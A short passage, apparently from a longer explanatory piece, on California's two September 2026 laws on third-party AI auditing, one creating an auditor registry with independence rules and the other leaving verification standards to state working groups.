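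Nobody has settled what an AI audit should check. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One creates a registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, and the other creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. But the second law only asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop the standards, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. So the six companies will probably hire their auditors before those standards exist.
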